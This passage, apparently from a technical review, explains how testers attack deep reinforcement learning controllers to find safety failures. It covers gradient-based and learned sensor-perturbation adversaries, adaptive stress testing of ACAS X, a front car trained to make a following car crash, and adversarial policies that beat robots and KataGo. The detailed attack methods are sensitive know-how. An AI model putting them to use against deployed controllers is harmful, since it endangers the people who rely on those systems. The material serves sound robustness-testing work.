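$$s^{k+1}=s^k+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{s^k}H(Q(s^k,\cdot),a^*)\bigr),\qquad s^0=s$$

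Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the scores favour $a^*$ less. After $K$ steps, no input has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. Versions with larger steps must move the result back into the permitted set, which is the projection the name refers to. With ten steps and a limit of 1/255 per pixel, the attack lowered an undefended network's Pong score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

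Either method can also steer the network towards a particular wrong action. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such attacks *targeted*. They become useful once some other method has identified which wrong action would do the most harm.

A flight controller outputs numbers instead of choosing from a list, so making one preferred action less likely is not a natural goal. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the false reading $\hat s$ that changes the action most:

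$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \bigl(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ describes the randomness the policy adds during training, so a change counts for more in a command that normally varies little. The search starts at the true reading, where the expression is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so it adds random noise to its steps to move away from that point.

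### Why the largest change may not do the most harm

In the one-variable loop, an error of $\delta$ changes the action by $0.7|\delta|$, so an attack that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 changes the action by the maximum amount at every step. Under this attack, $x$ settles into swings of ±0.047, which stay within the limit. A constant error of the same size changes the action by the same amount but moves $x$ by 0.14, three times as far, and breaks the limit. A filter that averaged the last two readings would cancel the alternating errors but not the constant one.

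The attack is based on a proof by Zhang and colleagues that the loss of expected return is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. The loss must therefore be small if the probabilities barely change, but a large change may also cause little loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest reward, while two expected returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities change by less than about 1 per cent.

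Attacks on a list of actions have a similar weakness. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, prove that an attack which always makes the preferred action less likely can miss the worst case. Their proof uses two decisions in a row. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the controller first chooses between carrying on and taking a safe exit worth 8. If it carries on, it faces a second choice between a right action worth 10 and a wrong one worth nothing. Without disturbance it carries on with probability 0.7 and then acts correctly with probability 0.9, for an expected return of

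$$0.7\times 9+0.3\times 8=8.7$$

If the adversary can shift each probability by up to 0.3, an attack that discourages the preferred action at both choices reduces the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, and the return falls to 7.2. The strongest adversary still discourages the preferred action at the second choice, but at the first it raises the probability of carrying on to 1. The controller then always reaches the second choice, where a mistake lowers the return most, and the return falls to 6. In an aircraft, the equivalent would be a false reading that keeps the controller on a marginal approach when it would otherwise have gone around.

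### Estimating the effect on future return

To take later consequences into account, an attack can use a *critic*, a network that estimates future return. The most useful kind is an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used the critic from the controller's own training. In the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give, the attack takes steps of size $\eta$ that lower the value of the resulting action:

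$$s^{k+1}=s^k-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{s^k}Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))\bigr)$$

The true state $s^0$ stays in the first position because a false reading changes the controller's action but not the aircraft's actual state. The original version changed the state in both positions, as if the false reading were true. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

This attack depends on having a good $Q$ network. PPO learns only a state-value function $V(s)$, which estimates the return from a state without considering individual actions. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that minimises $V(\hat s)$, but this finds a reading that describes a bad situation, not necessarily one that causes a harmful action. For example, the controller may respond to a false report of a stall with a recovery manoeuvre that does little harm in level flight. On Walker2d, the attack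 reduced a PPO controller's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while random noise reduced it to 4,480, so anyone who ran only those two tests would have thought the controller robust.

*Robust SARSA*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, brought that controller down to 914. It trains a new critic specifically for the attack. The name SARSA comes from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The tester runs the finished controller without disturbance, records these five items at every step, and fits a $Q$ network by minimising

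$$\sum_i\bigl[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\bigl[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2$$

The first sum pushes the estimated value of each action towards the reward it earns plus the discounted value of what follows, which keeps the estimates consistent from one step to the next. The second penalises sharp changes in value between an action and others close to it. Without this penalty, the network can estimate a steep drop in value where the real system has none, and misdirect the attack. The attack then uses the trained critic in the gradient formula above.

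The penalty usually made the attack stronger. On Hopper, the attack reduced the return to 779 with the penalty and 2,757 without it. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the attack was stronger without the penalty, reducing the return to 716, compared with 1,036 with it. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalty weights for each controller and kept the one that gave the strongest attack.

Robust SARSA can still miss the strongest attack because its critic learns from undisturbed runs. The critic values each action as if the sensor will read correctly from the next step on. In the two-decision example, it would give carrying on a value of 9 and the exit a value of 8. These values leave out the attack's own interference at the second decision, so Robust SARSA would push the controller towards the exit instead of finding the strongest attack.

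### The best adversary solves a decision problem of its own

An adversary that plans the whole sequence avoids this mistake. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, against a fixed controller, finding the best sequence of false readings is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary becomes the agent, and the controller becomes part of its environment. At each step the adversary sees the true state $s$, chooses a false reading $\hat s$ from the permitted set $B(s)$, and receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed. As in the state-adversarial model, only the reading is false, so the next state follows the rule

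$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The controller's expected return under the best adversary satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

A best adversary therefore exists under the usual mathematical conditions, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. If there are few states, the tester can calculate this adversary exactly by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

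The one-variable loop is simple enough to solve by hand by working backwards from the limit. The adversary can push $x$ past 0.13 in one step if $x$ is above 0.12. It needs two steps from above 0.10, three from above 0.06, and four from above −0.02. The loop behaves the same way on both sides of zero, so the adversary can force a violation within four steps from anywhere inside the limit.

The proof assumes that the controller's action depends only on the current reading. If the controller has a memory or an input filter, the adversary's state must include the contents of that memory or filter. If the claim limits the average error over a second, the state must include the adversary's recent errors, because they determine how much error it can still add.

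Testing a safety claim also requires a different reward for the adversary. The tester can give it a reward of 1 when the run first breaks the safety limit, end the run there, and give it zero otherwise. The adversary's expected total reward, without discounting, then equals the probability of a violation.

Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a robot with dozens of continuous readings. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead trained the adversary as a reinforcement learning agent, a method that later papers call *SA-RL*. A neural network receives the true state and outputs an error for each reading. The program clips the errors to the budget, passes the false readings to the controller, and runs the simulator for one step. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, and after each batch of steps PPO updates the adversary's network to lower the controller's reward further.

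On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust SARSA typically made the robots stop, so they still earned a small positive return. The SA-RL adversary made them move backwards, and their returns became negative.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the controller. It is therefore suitable for testing a complete system with a monitor, a switch and a fallback, because an on-off switch has no useful gradient. Its drawback is the size of the search, since the adversary must choose an error for every reading. That means 111 numbers per step for Ant and more than 28,000 for an Atari policy.

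### Choosing the bad action first

Sun and colleagues reduced the search by dividing the work between two components. A policy usually has far fewer possible actions than readings, and a false reading affects the system only through the action it causes. Their method, *PA-AD*, therefore trains a network called the *director* to choose the direction in which the controller's behaviour should change. A second component, the *actor*, finds a false reading that produces the change. For a controller with continuous commands, each step runs as follows:

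1. The director sees the true state $s$ and names a target action $\hat a$, such as full left rudder.
2. The actor searches the permitted readings for the one that brings the controller's action closest to the target, $\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|$.
3. The controller acts on that reading, and the simulator takes a step.
4. The director receives the negative of the controller's reward and learns from it.

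The actor does not need training because its task is the targeted gradient attack described earlier, which Sun and colleagues solved with a single FGSM step. When the controller chooses from a list of actions, the actor's task is instead to make the target action's score the highest.

For a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, the director chooses a direction in which to change the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that a best attack always lies at such an extreme, so the director only needs to consider directions. They also prove that the best possible director produces the best possible adversary.

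These proofs assume that both tasks are solved exactly. In practice, a single FGSM step may miss the best reading, and the director may learn a suboptimal strategy. SA-RL may also fall short of the optimal attack, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for both methods. A trained adversary therefore shows that the controller's return can fall at least as low as it did in the test, but a better adversary might push it lower.

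### How the attacks compared

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO controllers for four simulated robots, none of them trained to resist attack. The figures are average returns over 50 runs, with the standard budgets used in this research:

| | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
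| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Random noise reduced the Ant controller's return by 7 per cent, while PA-AD made it strongly negative. In every row, the attacks that consider future return did more damage than the one that only maximises the change in action. PA-AD was the strongest attack on three robots, by the widest margin on Ant, which has the most sensor readings. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, but the difference was smaller than the combined spread of the two results.

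In the Atari tests, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, PA-AD reduced a DQN policy's score in Pong from 21 to −21. SA-RL, another learned adversary trained for the same number of steps, reduced it only to 20. The simple gradient attack that discourages the preferred action reduced it to −10 without any training. Withstanding a learned adversary that failed to train is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding the simple gradient attack.

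A later comparison did not reproduce the 2021 ranking. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) reimplemented all three learned attacks and ran them on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They tested controllers from six training methods meant to provide robustness, for 18 combinations of method and robot. Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in ten combinations, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD had the most attempts. Many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs, and the controllers and software differed from those of 2021, so the results do not show that Robust SARSA is the best attack in general. They do give testers good reason to run all three attacks, with settings tuned to the controller.

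### Matching the attack to the test

Which attacks a tester can use depends on how much of the controller they can see. FGSM, PGD, Robust SARSA and PA-AD all need gradients, while SA-RL needs only to run the controller in a simulator and observe the states and rewards. When a supplier won't release the weights, a tester can train a copy. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, called Snooping, in 2021. They recorded the controller's readings and actions over 100 runs, trained a second network to imitate the controller, and used that network to calculate false readings. On HalfCheetah this reduced the return to 1,637, slightly lower than the 1,836 from the same attack on the real network. On Ant it was much less effective, leaving a return of 3,668, compared with 1,759 when the real network was used.

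When a controller takes a few dozen readings, the tester can also estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each reading and recording the action. That takes 60 queries for 30 readings, which is practical in a simulator, but more than 56,000 for an Atari policy.

Some security tests withhold the network's weights from the adversary to simulate an outside attacker. A safety test should use all the information available, because a sensor can drift in the worst direction by chance, and restricting the adversary's information only makes that failure harder to find.

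Attacks that take more future steps into account need more computation. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per control step and PGD perhaps ten. Robust SARSA requires training only one network, a critic, on runs of the fixed controller. An example command in the software from Andam and colleagues trains that critic on 100,000 steps, a twentieth of the two million they used to train each controller. SA-RL and PA-AD require training an agent from scratch, with all the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning. It makes sense to start with the attacks that need the least computation, since a single violation refutes an "always" claim.

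The effect of a false reading also depends on the type of action. If the controller picks the highest-scoring action from a list, a false reading changes nothing until it makes a different action score highest, so an attack can fail at one budget and succeed at a slightly larger one. If the controller outputs a continuous command, each error usually shifts the command a little, and the harm comes from these shifts adding up.

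Finally, the adversary may act at every step or only at some. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by another team in which the adversary could disturb only some steps, and planned its attacks to lure the agent into a chosen state. The timing of errors can matter more than their number. In the one-variable loop, four consecutive errors of −0.1 are enough to break the limit, starting from rest. If the sensor is wrong only at every second step, $x$ never rises above 0.093, even after 1,500 such errors. A claim that limits how often a sensor may be wrong must therefore also limit how many wrong readings may come in a row.

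## Searching for failures in the physics, the surroundings and other agents

A controller with perfect sensors can still fail if the aircraft is heavier than its designers assumed, a gust arrives in the middle of a turn, or another vehicle brakes sharply. To look for such failures, testers change the simulated world rather than the sensor readings. Engineers call this search *falsification*. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with formal verification, which checks every case in a mathematical model. Falsification can handle much larger systems because it only looks for failures, but it generally cannot prove that there are none.

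### Scoring near misses

For a claim with a single limit, the search can use the smallest margin during the run as its score. If the aircraft must stay within 15 m of its path and also bank by no more than 60 degrees, the tester can express each margin as a fraction of its limit and take the smaller one:

$$m=\min_{t}\ \min\left(\frac{15-e_t}{15},\ \frac{60-|\phi_t|}{60}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the path error in metres and $\phi_t$ the bank angle in degrees. A run that reaches 12 m and 57 degrees has margins of 0.2 and 0.05, so its score is 0.05. The search then runs as a loop:

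1. List everything that may vary, such as the starting state, the aircraft's mass, and the time and strength of each gust, and take the range of each from the claim.
2. Choose one combination and run the controller in closed loop to the end of the time horizon.
3. Record the score.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next combination.
5. Stop at a violation (a negative score) or when the computing budget runs out, and save the settings and random seed so that the run can be repeated.

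Search methods differ mainly in step 4. Random search ignores the scores. If a violation requires five quantities each to lie in the worst tenth of its range, independent random draws meet all five conditions about once in 100,000 runs.

An evolutionary method keeps the combinations with the lowest scores, changes them slightly and tests the new versions. In a favourable case, each round narrows the search to the worst tenth of the previous region, and five rounds of 200 runs are enough, for a total of 1,000 runs. But this works only if combinations that nearly fail are close to ones that do. If the safety margin stays large until one specific combination causes a sudden loss of control, the scores can't guide the search and the method does little better than chance.

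Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the score of an untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then runs the combination that looks most promising given both. It suits slow simulators, where the tester has time for only a few hundred runs, but it usually works poorly when there are many quantities to vary.

All of these methods choose a list of numbers before the run starts, which can become very long. In the aircraft study by Marquis and colleagues, the adversary can change six aerodynamic coefficients 25 times a second, so the list for a 120-second flight would contain 18,000 numbers. Reinforcement learning instead trains a network that observes the current state and chooses the next disturbance. Such an adversary can time its disturbances for when the controller is vulnerable, but it needs many runs to train and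 may fail to learn.

When even single runs are too slow, a tester can estimate the damage from a change without simulating it. For their altered kitchens, Wang and Liu recorded the policy in the normal kitchen and used its gradients to estimate how much each single change would reduce the policy's likelihood of repeating its recorded actions. They then combined the changes with the largest estimated effects. The estimate ignores how one altered action affects everything that follows, so layouts chosen this way still need to be tested in a full run.

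### Looking for likely failures

A search that only minimises the margin tends to find failures that nobody needs to worry about. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It therefore needs a probability model $p(x\mid s)$ for each disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The adversary receives the reward

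$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, which guides the adversary before it has found a failure. Adding the log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest reward for the most likely failure.

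Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, a gust of $z$ standard deviations then adds $-z^2/2$ to the adversary's reward. Suppose also that either a single gust of 4 standard deviations or ten successive gusts of 1.5 standard deviations can cause a failure. The single gust reduces the reward by 8, and the ten gusts reduce it by 11.25. The adversary therefore gets more reward from the single gust, which is about 26 times as likely under the model.

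The failure bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough. With a bonus of zero, the single gust would earn −8 and a calm run that missed failure by 5 units would earn −5, so the adversary would do best by causing no failure.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) states that the aim was to ensure ACAS X was robust enough to replace the existing system, TCAS. The designers of ACAS X computed its instructions with dynamic programming, which works out the best action from an explicit probability model, rather than with deep reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows how the search performs on a complex safety system but gives no evidence about neural networks.

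The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state. The adversary did not need that state because it chose only the seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. Every disturbance therefore came from the probability model, and repeating the seeds reproduced the run. The team chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far and extends the promising branches most often. With equal computing time, this search found clearly more near collisions than random sampling.

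The search looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. The team started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst course of events, so these figures are not collision rates. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

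Many of the failures required a rare combination of events. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. A more useful discovery involved three aircraft that coordinated in pairs. Each received conflicting messages from the other two, and they were all instructed to follow the same climb rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

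Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other succeeded. They searched for each system's failures from 2,700 starting positions, and found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A tester could use the same method to compare a learned controller with the conventional one it would replace. The comparison is slightly loose because once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft follow different paths, and the same seeds may produce different disturbances.

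### A car that makes the one behind it crash

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested neural networks that control a car in simulation. Two cars drive along a straight motorway. The network under test controls the rear car and tries to stay two seconds behind the front one. An adversarial agent drives the front car and chooses its acceleration every 0.04 seconds. The agent's reward is the inverse of the time gap, capped at 100, so the reward rises as the rear car gets closer.

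The team limited the front car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and kept its speed within a set range so that it would drive plausibly. Each run lasted five minutes or until a collision, and the road's grip varied at random. The adversary could not alter the rear car's readings.

One of the networks had learned by imitation, which means copying examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. For each network and speed range, the team trained five adversaries for 2,500 runs each. The average number of collisions per adversary was:

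| Front car's speed | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In total, the imitation-trained network had 11,227 collisions and the other had 16. Both had trained with the front car at 17 to 30 m/s, so the imitation-trained network failed even under familiar conditions. It kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was braking. The adversaries learned to open a gap, wait for the rear car to speed up, and then brake hard.

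An ordinary test had misleadingly made the imitation-trained network look safer. Kuutti and colleagues report that neither network crashed in ten hours of driving behind a car that followed manually designed manoeuvres. The imitation-trained network stayed at least 1.74 seconds behind the car ahead, while the other came within 1.11 seconds.

The adversaries had far more time than the manual test, though. In the 17 to 30 m/s range, they took an average of 563 runs, or about 47 hours of driving, to reach the first collision. A fair comparison would run the manual test for as many hours.

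The collision counts also depend on how well each adversary learned. An adversary allowed to drive at 17 to 35 m/s caused fewer collisions with the imitation-trained network than one limited to 17 to 30 m/s, even though it could do everything the limited one could. The adversaries with the wider range must therefore have used it poorly. Those that never made the other network crash may also have learned poorly. The experiment tested only one network of each kind, so it does not show that reinforcement learning generally produces safer drivers than imitation. The networks also differed in design, since only the more robust one had a memory and a reading of its own acceleration.

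### Opponents that win without playing well

The front car caused crashes by simple physical means, but an opponent can also exploit the way a network responds to unusual sights. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play, in which networks improve by competing against versions of one another, for at least 680 million steps. The team then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

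The new blocker won 86 per cent of contests, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the team replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values. The runner then won 99 per cent of contests against the new blocker, but did worse than before against the normal one. The new blocker had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, without physically obstructing it.

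Behaving strangely was not enough for a blocker to win. Blockers won less than 1 per cent of the time when they moved at random or lay still, so a tester who tried a few odd opponents would have found no failures.

Training the runner further against the new blocker reduced that blocker's success rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. It won by lying down and tripping the runner, which suggests that the extra training removed one weakness but left another.

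These runners were not exceptionally skilled, and much stronger networks might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could also query KataGo's network, but it could not see the weights.

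The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary against this protected version. The second adversary lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected program without search and 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, where the team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of games against the original program at ten million visits per move.

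The adversary learned to exploit KataGo without learning to play Go well, and it lost to amateurs. Human experts could use the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training. This made the ring attack less successful but did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new adversary, trained against the updated version, that won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits with another form of the attack.

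A controller can therefore be very skilled on average and still fail in ways that an opponent can trigger almost at will. Go should have been a good case for robustness, because the program had trained against a strong opponent (itself) from the beginning. The defences also show that after a controller has learned to resist one attack, it needs another search for failures with a new adversary.

The win rates do not carry over to the control of a plant, because a Go opponent can choose freely among hundreds of moves to beat the program, while wind and wear are undirected and physically limited. A fusion reactor has no opponent, so searching its disturbances for failures would be closer to the aircraft study below. The runner's weakness to unusual postures is more relevant to machines that work around people and vehicles and whose networks receive detailed readings of them. In sumo contests,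 Gleave and colleagues found four-legged robots harder to exploit than humanoids, which observed more joints in their opponents. This fits the idea that a controller is harder to exploit when an opponent can influence fewer of its readings, although the two kinds of robot also differed in other ways.

Traffic adds a further difficulty, because road users depend on one another to behave sensibly. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible driving policy may be exploitable. A car that allowed for every swerve oncoming traffic could make would be unable to use a two-way road. Testers who claim that a driving controller is robust must therefore limit what the other drivers may do, as Kuutti and colleagues did with the front car.

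### Changing the aircraft's aerodynamics

In the study by Marquis and colleagues, the adversary alters the aircraft's physics by changing six coefficients, which the simulator uses to calculate how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and the air. Three of them determine the aerodynamic forces, and the other three determine the turning moments. The limits on how far each coefficient may depart from its normal value, and how quickly it may change, come from flight data.

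The team compared a controller trained against such an adversary for 1,000 rounds with a conventional one designed from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Each flew 1,000 simulated trials with random changes to the coefficients and 1,000 with adversarial ones:

| | Random changes | Adversarial changes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: mean path error | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 21% |
| Conventional: mean path error | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 20% |
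| Learned: largest error, averaged over trials | 6.50 m | 8.02 m | 23% |
| Conventional: largest error, averaged over trials | 9.90 m | 12.12 m | 22% |

The learned controller followed the path more closely in every condition. It already had this advantage under random changes, and the adversary increased both controllers' errors by about the same proportion, so the learned controller was no less sensitive to the attack in these tests.

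The choice of adversary may also have favoured the learned controller. The adversary in the earlier comparison of learned controllers had trained against a conventional one. If Marquis and colleagues reused it here, the attack targeted the conventional design, and an adversary trained against the learned controller might harm that controller more. They warn that their results reflect particular designs and tuning and should not be generalised.

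The adversary usually held the coefficients at their limits, but it varied them rapidly as the aircraft came out of a turn into level flight, particularly those for the sideways force and the rolling moment. A tester could therefore concentrate further searches on the changes between manoeuvres.

### Failures that are not the controller's fault

An adversary exploits whatever lowers the score, including errors in the simulator. A simple simulator might calculate a rudder's return to its neutral position as

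$$x_{k+1}=\left(1-\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\right)x_k$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\tau$ the rudder's response time. With a time step of 0.04 seconds, an adversary that can reduce $\tau$ to 0.018 seconds makes the factor −1.22, and the simulated rudder swings wider at every step. A real rudder with so short a response time would simply settle faster. If the tester halves the time step, the factor becomes −0.11 and the swings die out. A failure that disappears when the time step shrinks comes from the arithmetic, so the tester should repeat every failure with a smaller step before blaming the controller.

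Other scenarios are calculated correctly but could not happen in reality. The most slippery road in the tests by Kuutti and colleagues had a coefficient of friction of 0.4, so tyres can slow a car by at most about 3.9 m/s². The adversary could brake the front car at up to 6 m/s². Unless the simulator also applies the friction to the front car, that car can brake harder than a real car could on the same road. Starting states can also be unrealistic. Lee and colleagues describe a near collision that began with two aircraft in positions they might never have reached in normal flight. Wang and Liu avoided this problem by allowing only kitchen layouts that ordinary play could produce.

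A possible scenario may still leave the controller no way out. For the two cars, braking distances provide a rough check. If both are travelling at speed $v$ and the front car brakes at $a_1$ while the rear one can manage only $a_2$, the rear car needs a gap of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a_2}-\frac{v^2}{2a_1}$$

At 30 m/s, with $a_1=6$ and $a_2=3.9$ m/s², this is about 40 m. A two-second gap is 60 m, so a car that kept its distance and braked at once could avoid the collision even on the slippery road. The tester can therefore attribute a crash that starts from that gap to the controller. By contrast, Kuutti and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which the adversary rammed the tested car from behind at high speed.

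Sometimes a controller could avoid the failure, but only by performing worse in another way. Some of the near collisions with ACAS X happened after an aircraft suddenly dived or climbed towards another just as the two were about to pass. Earlier warnings could prevent some of these, but pilots would also receive more unnecessary alerts. The designers have to decide whether to accept that trade-off, because the search can only reveal it.

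Finally, thousands of failures may come from a single flaw. Kuutti and colleagues found that each adversary they trained tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, which differed between training runs. The two strategies they describe in detail both exploited the same habit of accelerating to close a gap. The tester should therefore train several adversaries and group the resulting failures by cause. Lee and colleagues did this grouping by hand.

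Rewarding the adversary for variety also helps. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, added four kinds of bonus, including one for visiting a wide range of states and one for behaving differently from earlier versions of the adversary. In their tests of the contest between runner and blocker, a blocker trained with their method won 83.91 per cent of the time, more than one trained with the original method. Their blocker learned to intercept the runner, while the original method's blocker collapsed on the ground. They also found that a controller trained to resist attack could withstand an adversary trained with one bonus but fail against an adversary trained with another. Engineers can group failures by cause to learn what to repair, but they need a separate estimate of how often each will occur in service.

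## Checking that the attacks were strong enough

A failure under attack disproves the claim that a controller always behaves as required. If the controller withstands the attack, it may be robust or the adversary may have been weak, and the test record looks the same in both cases.

Suppose the tester tries adversaries $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$, all within the disturbance set, and $J(\nu)$ is the controller's expected return under adversary $\nu$. Then

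$$\min_{\nu}J(\nu)\ \le\ \min_{i\le n}J(\nu_i)$$

The true worst case over every permitted adversary is at least as bad as the worst case the tester found. Apart from sampling error, a test can therefore overstate the controller's robustness but not understate it, and the result alone does not show how large the overstatement is. In 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, one attack barely affected a Walker2d controller, but another removed most of its return.

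The problem is most serious for controllers trained to resist attack because, as with KataGo, the training may have removed only the weaknesses that the standard attacks exploit.

### How controllers learn to resist attack

*SA-Reg*, from the same 2020 paper, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each state $s$ in the training data, it looks for the permitted false reading that changes the policy's action probabilities most, and penalises that change:

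$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\kappa$ produces a controller that reacts little to small false changes in its readings, but it also reacts little to small real changes.

*Radial* keeps the ordinary loss but changes the probabilities that go into it. It calculates the range of outputs the network could give for any permitted reading. It then trains the network as if every better-than-average action had its lowest probability in that range and every worse-than-average action had its highest.

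SA-Reg and Radial both consider one step at a time, while *WocaR-RL* trains an extra critic to estimate the return if the attack continues at every later step. The policy then learns to prefer actions that this critic values highly.

*ATLA* alternates between training an adversary against the current controller and training the controller while that adversary disturbs its readings. SA-ATLA uses the SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD.

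*Advis*, a method from Andam and colleagues, estimates the return under attack from undisturbed runs that the training has already recorded. It gives each run the weight

$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ stands for the pessimistic probabilities that Radial uses. If an attack could lower the probability of a recorded action from 0.5 to 0.4, the run counts 0.8 times as much, and after ten such steps it counts only 0.11 times. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the weights could shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously, so Advis calculates them over short stretches of a run.

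### Testing with 2,328 adversaries

In two papers from September 2026, Andam and colleagues, who created Advis, tested these methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. How well a learned attack works depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they tried 776 combinations: 144 for Robust SARSA, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which gave 2,328 adversaries per method and robot. Earlier papers used between 30 and 216 adversaries and often did not report which settings they had tried.

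The large number was necessary because settings that worked well against one controller seldom worked well against another. For six defences, the team listed the strongest 5 per cent of the PA-AD settings, about 22 per defence. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low. A tester who copies an attack's settings from a paper, or tunes them on a different controller, may therefore be running a weak attack without knowing it.

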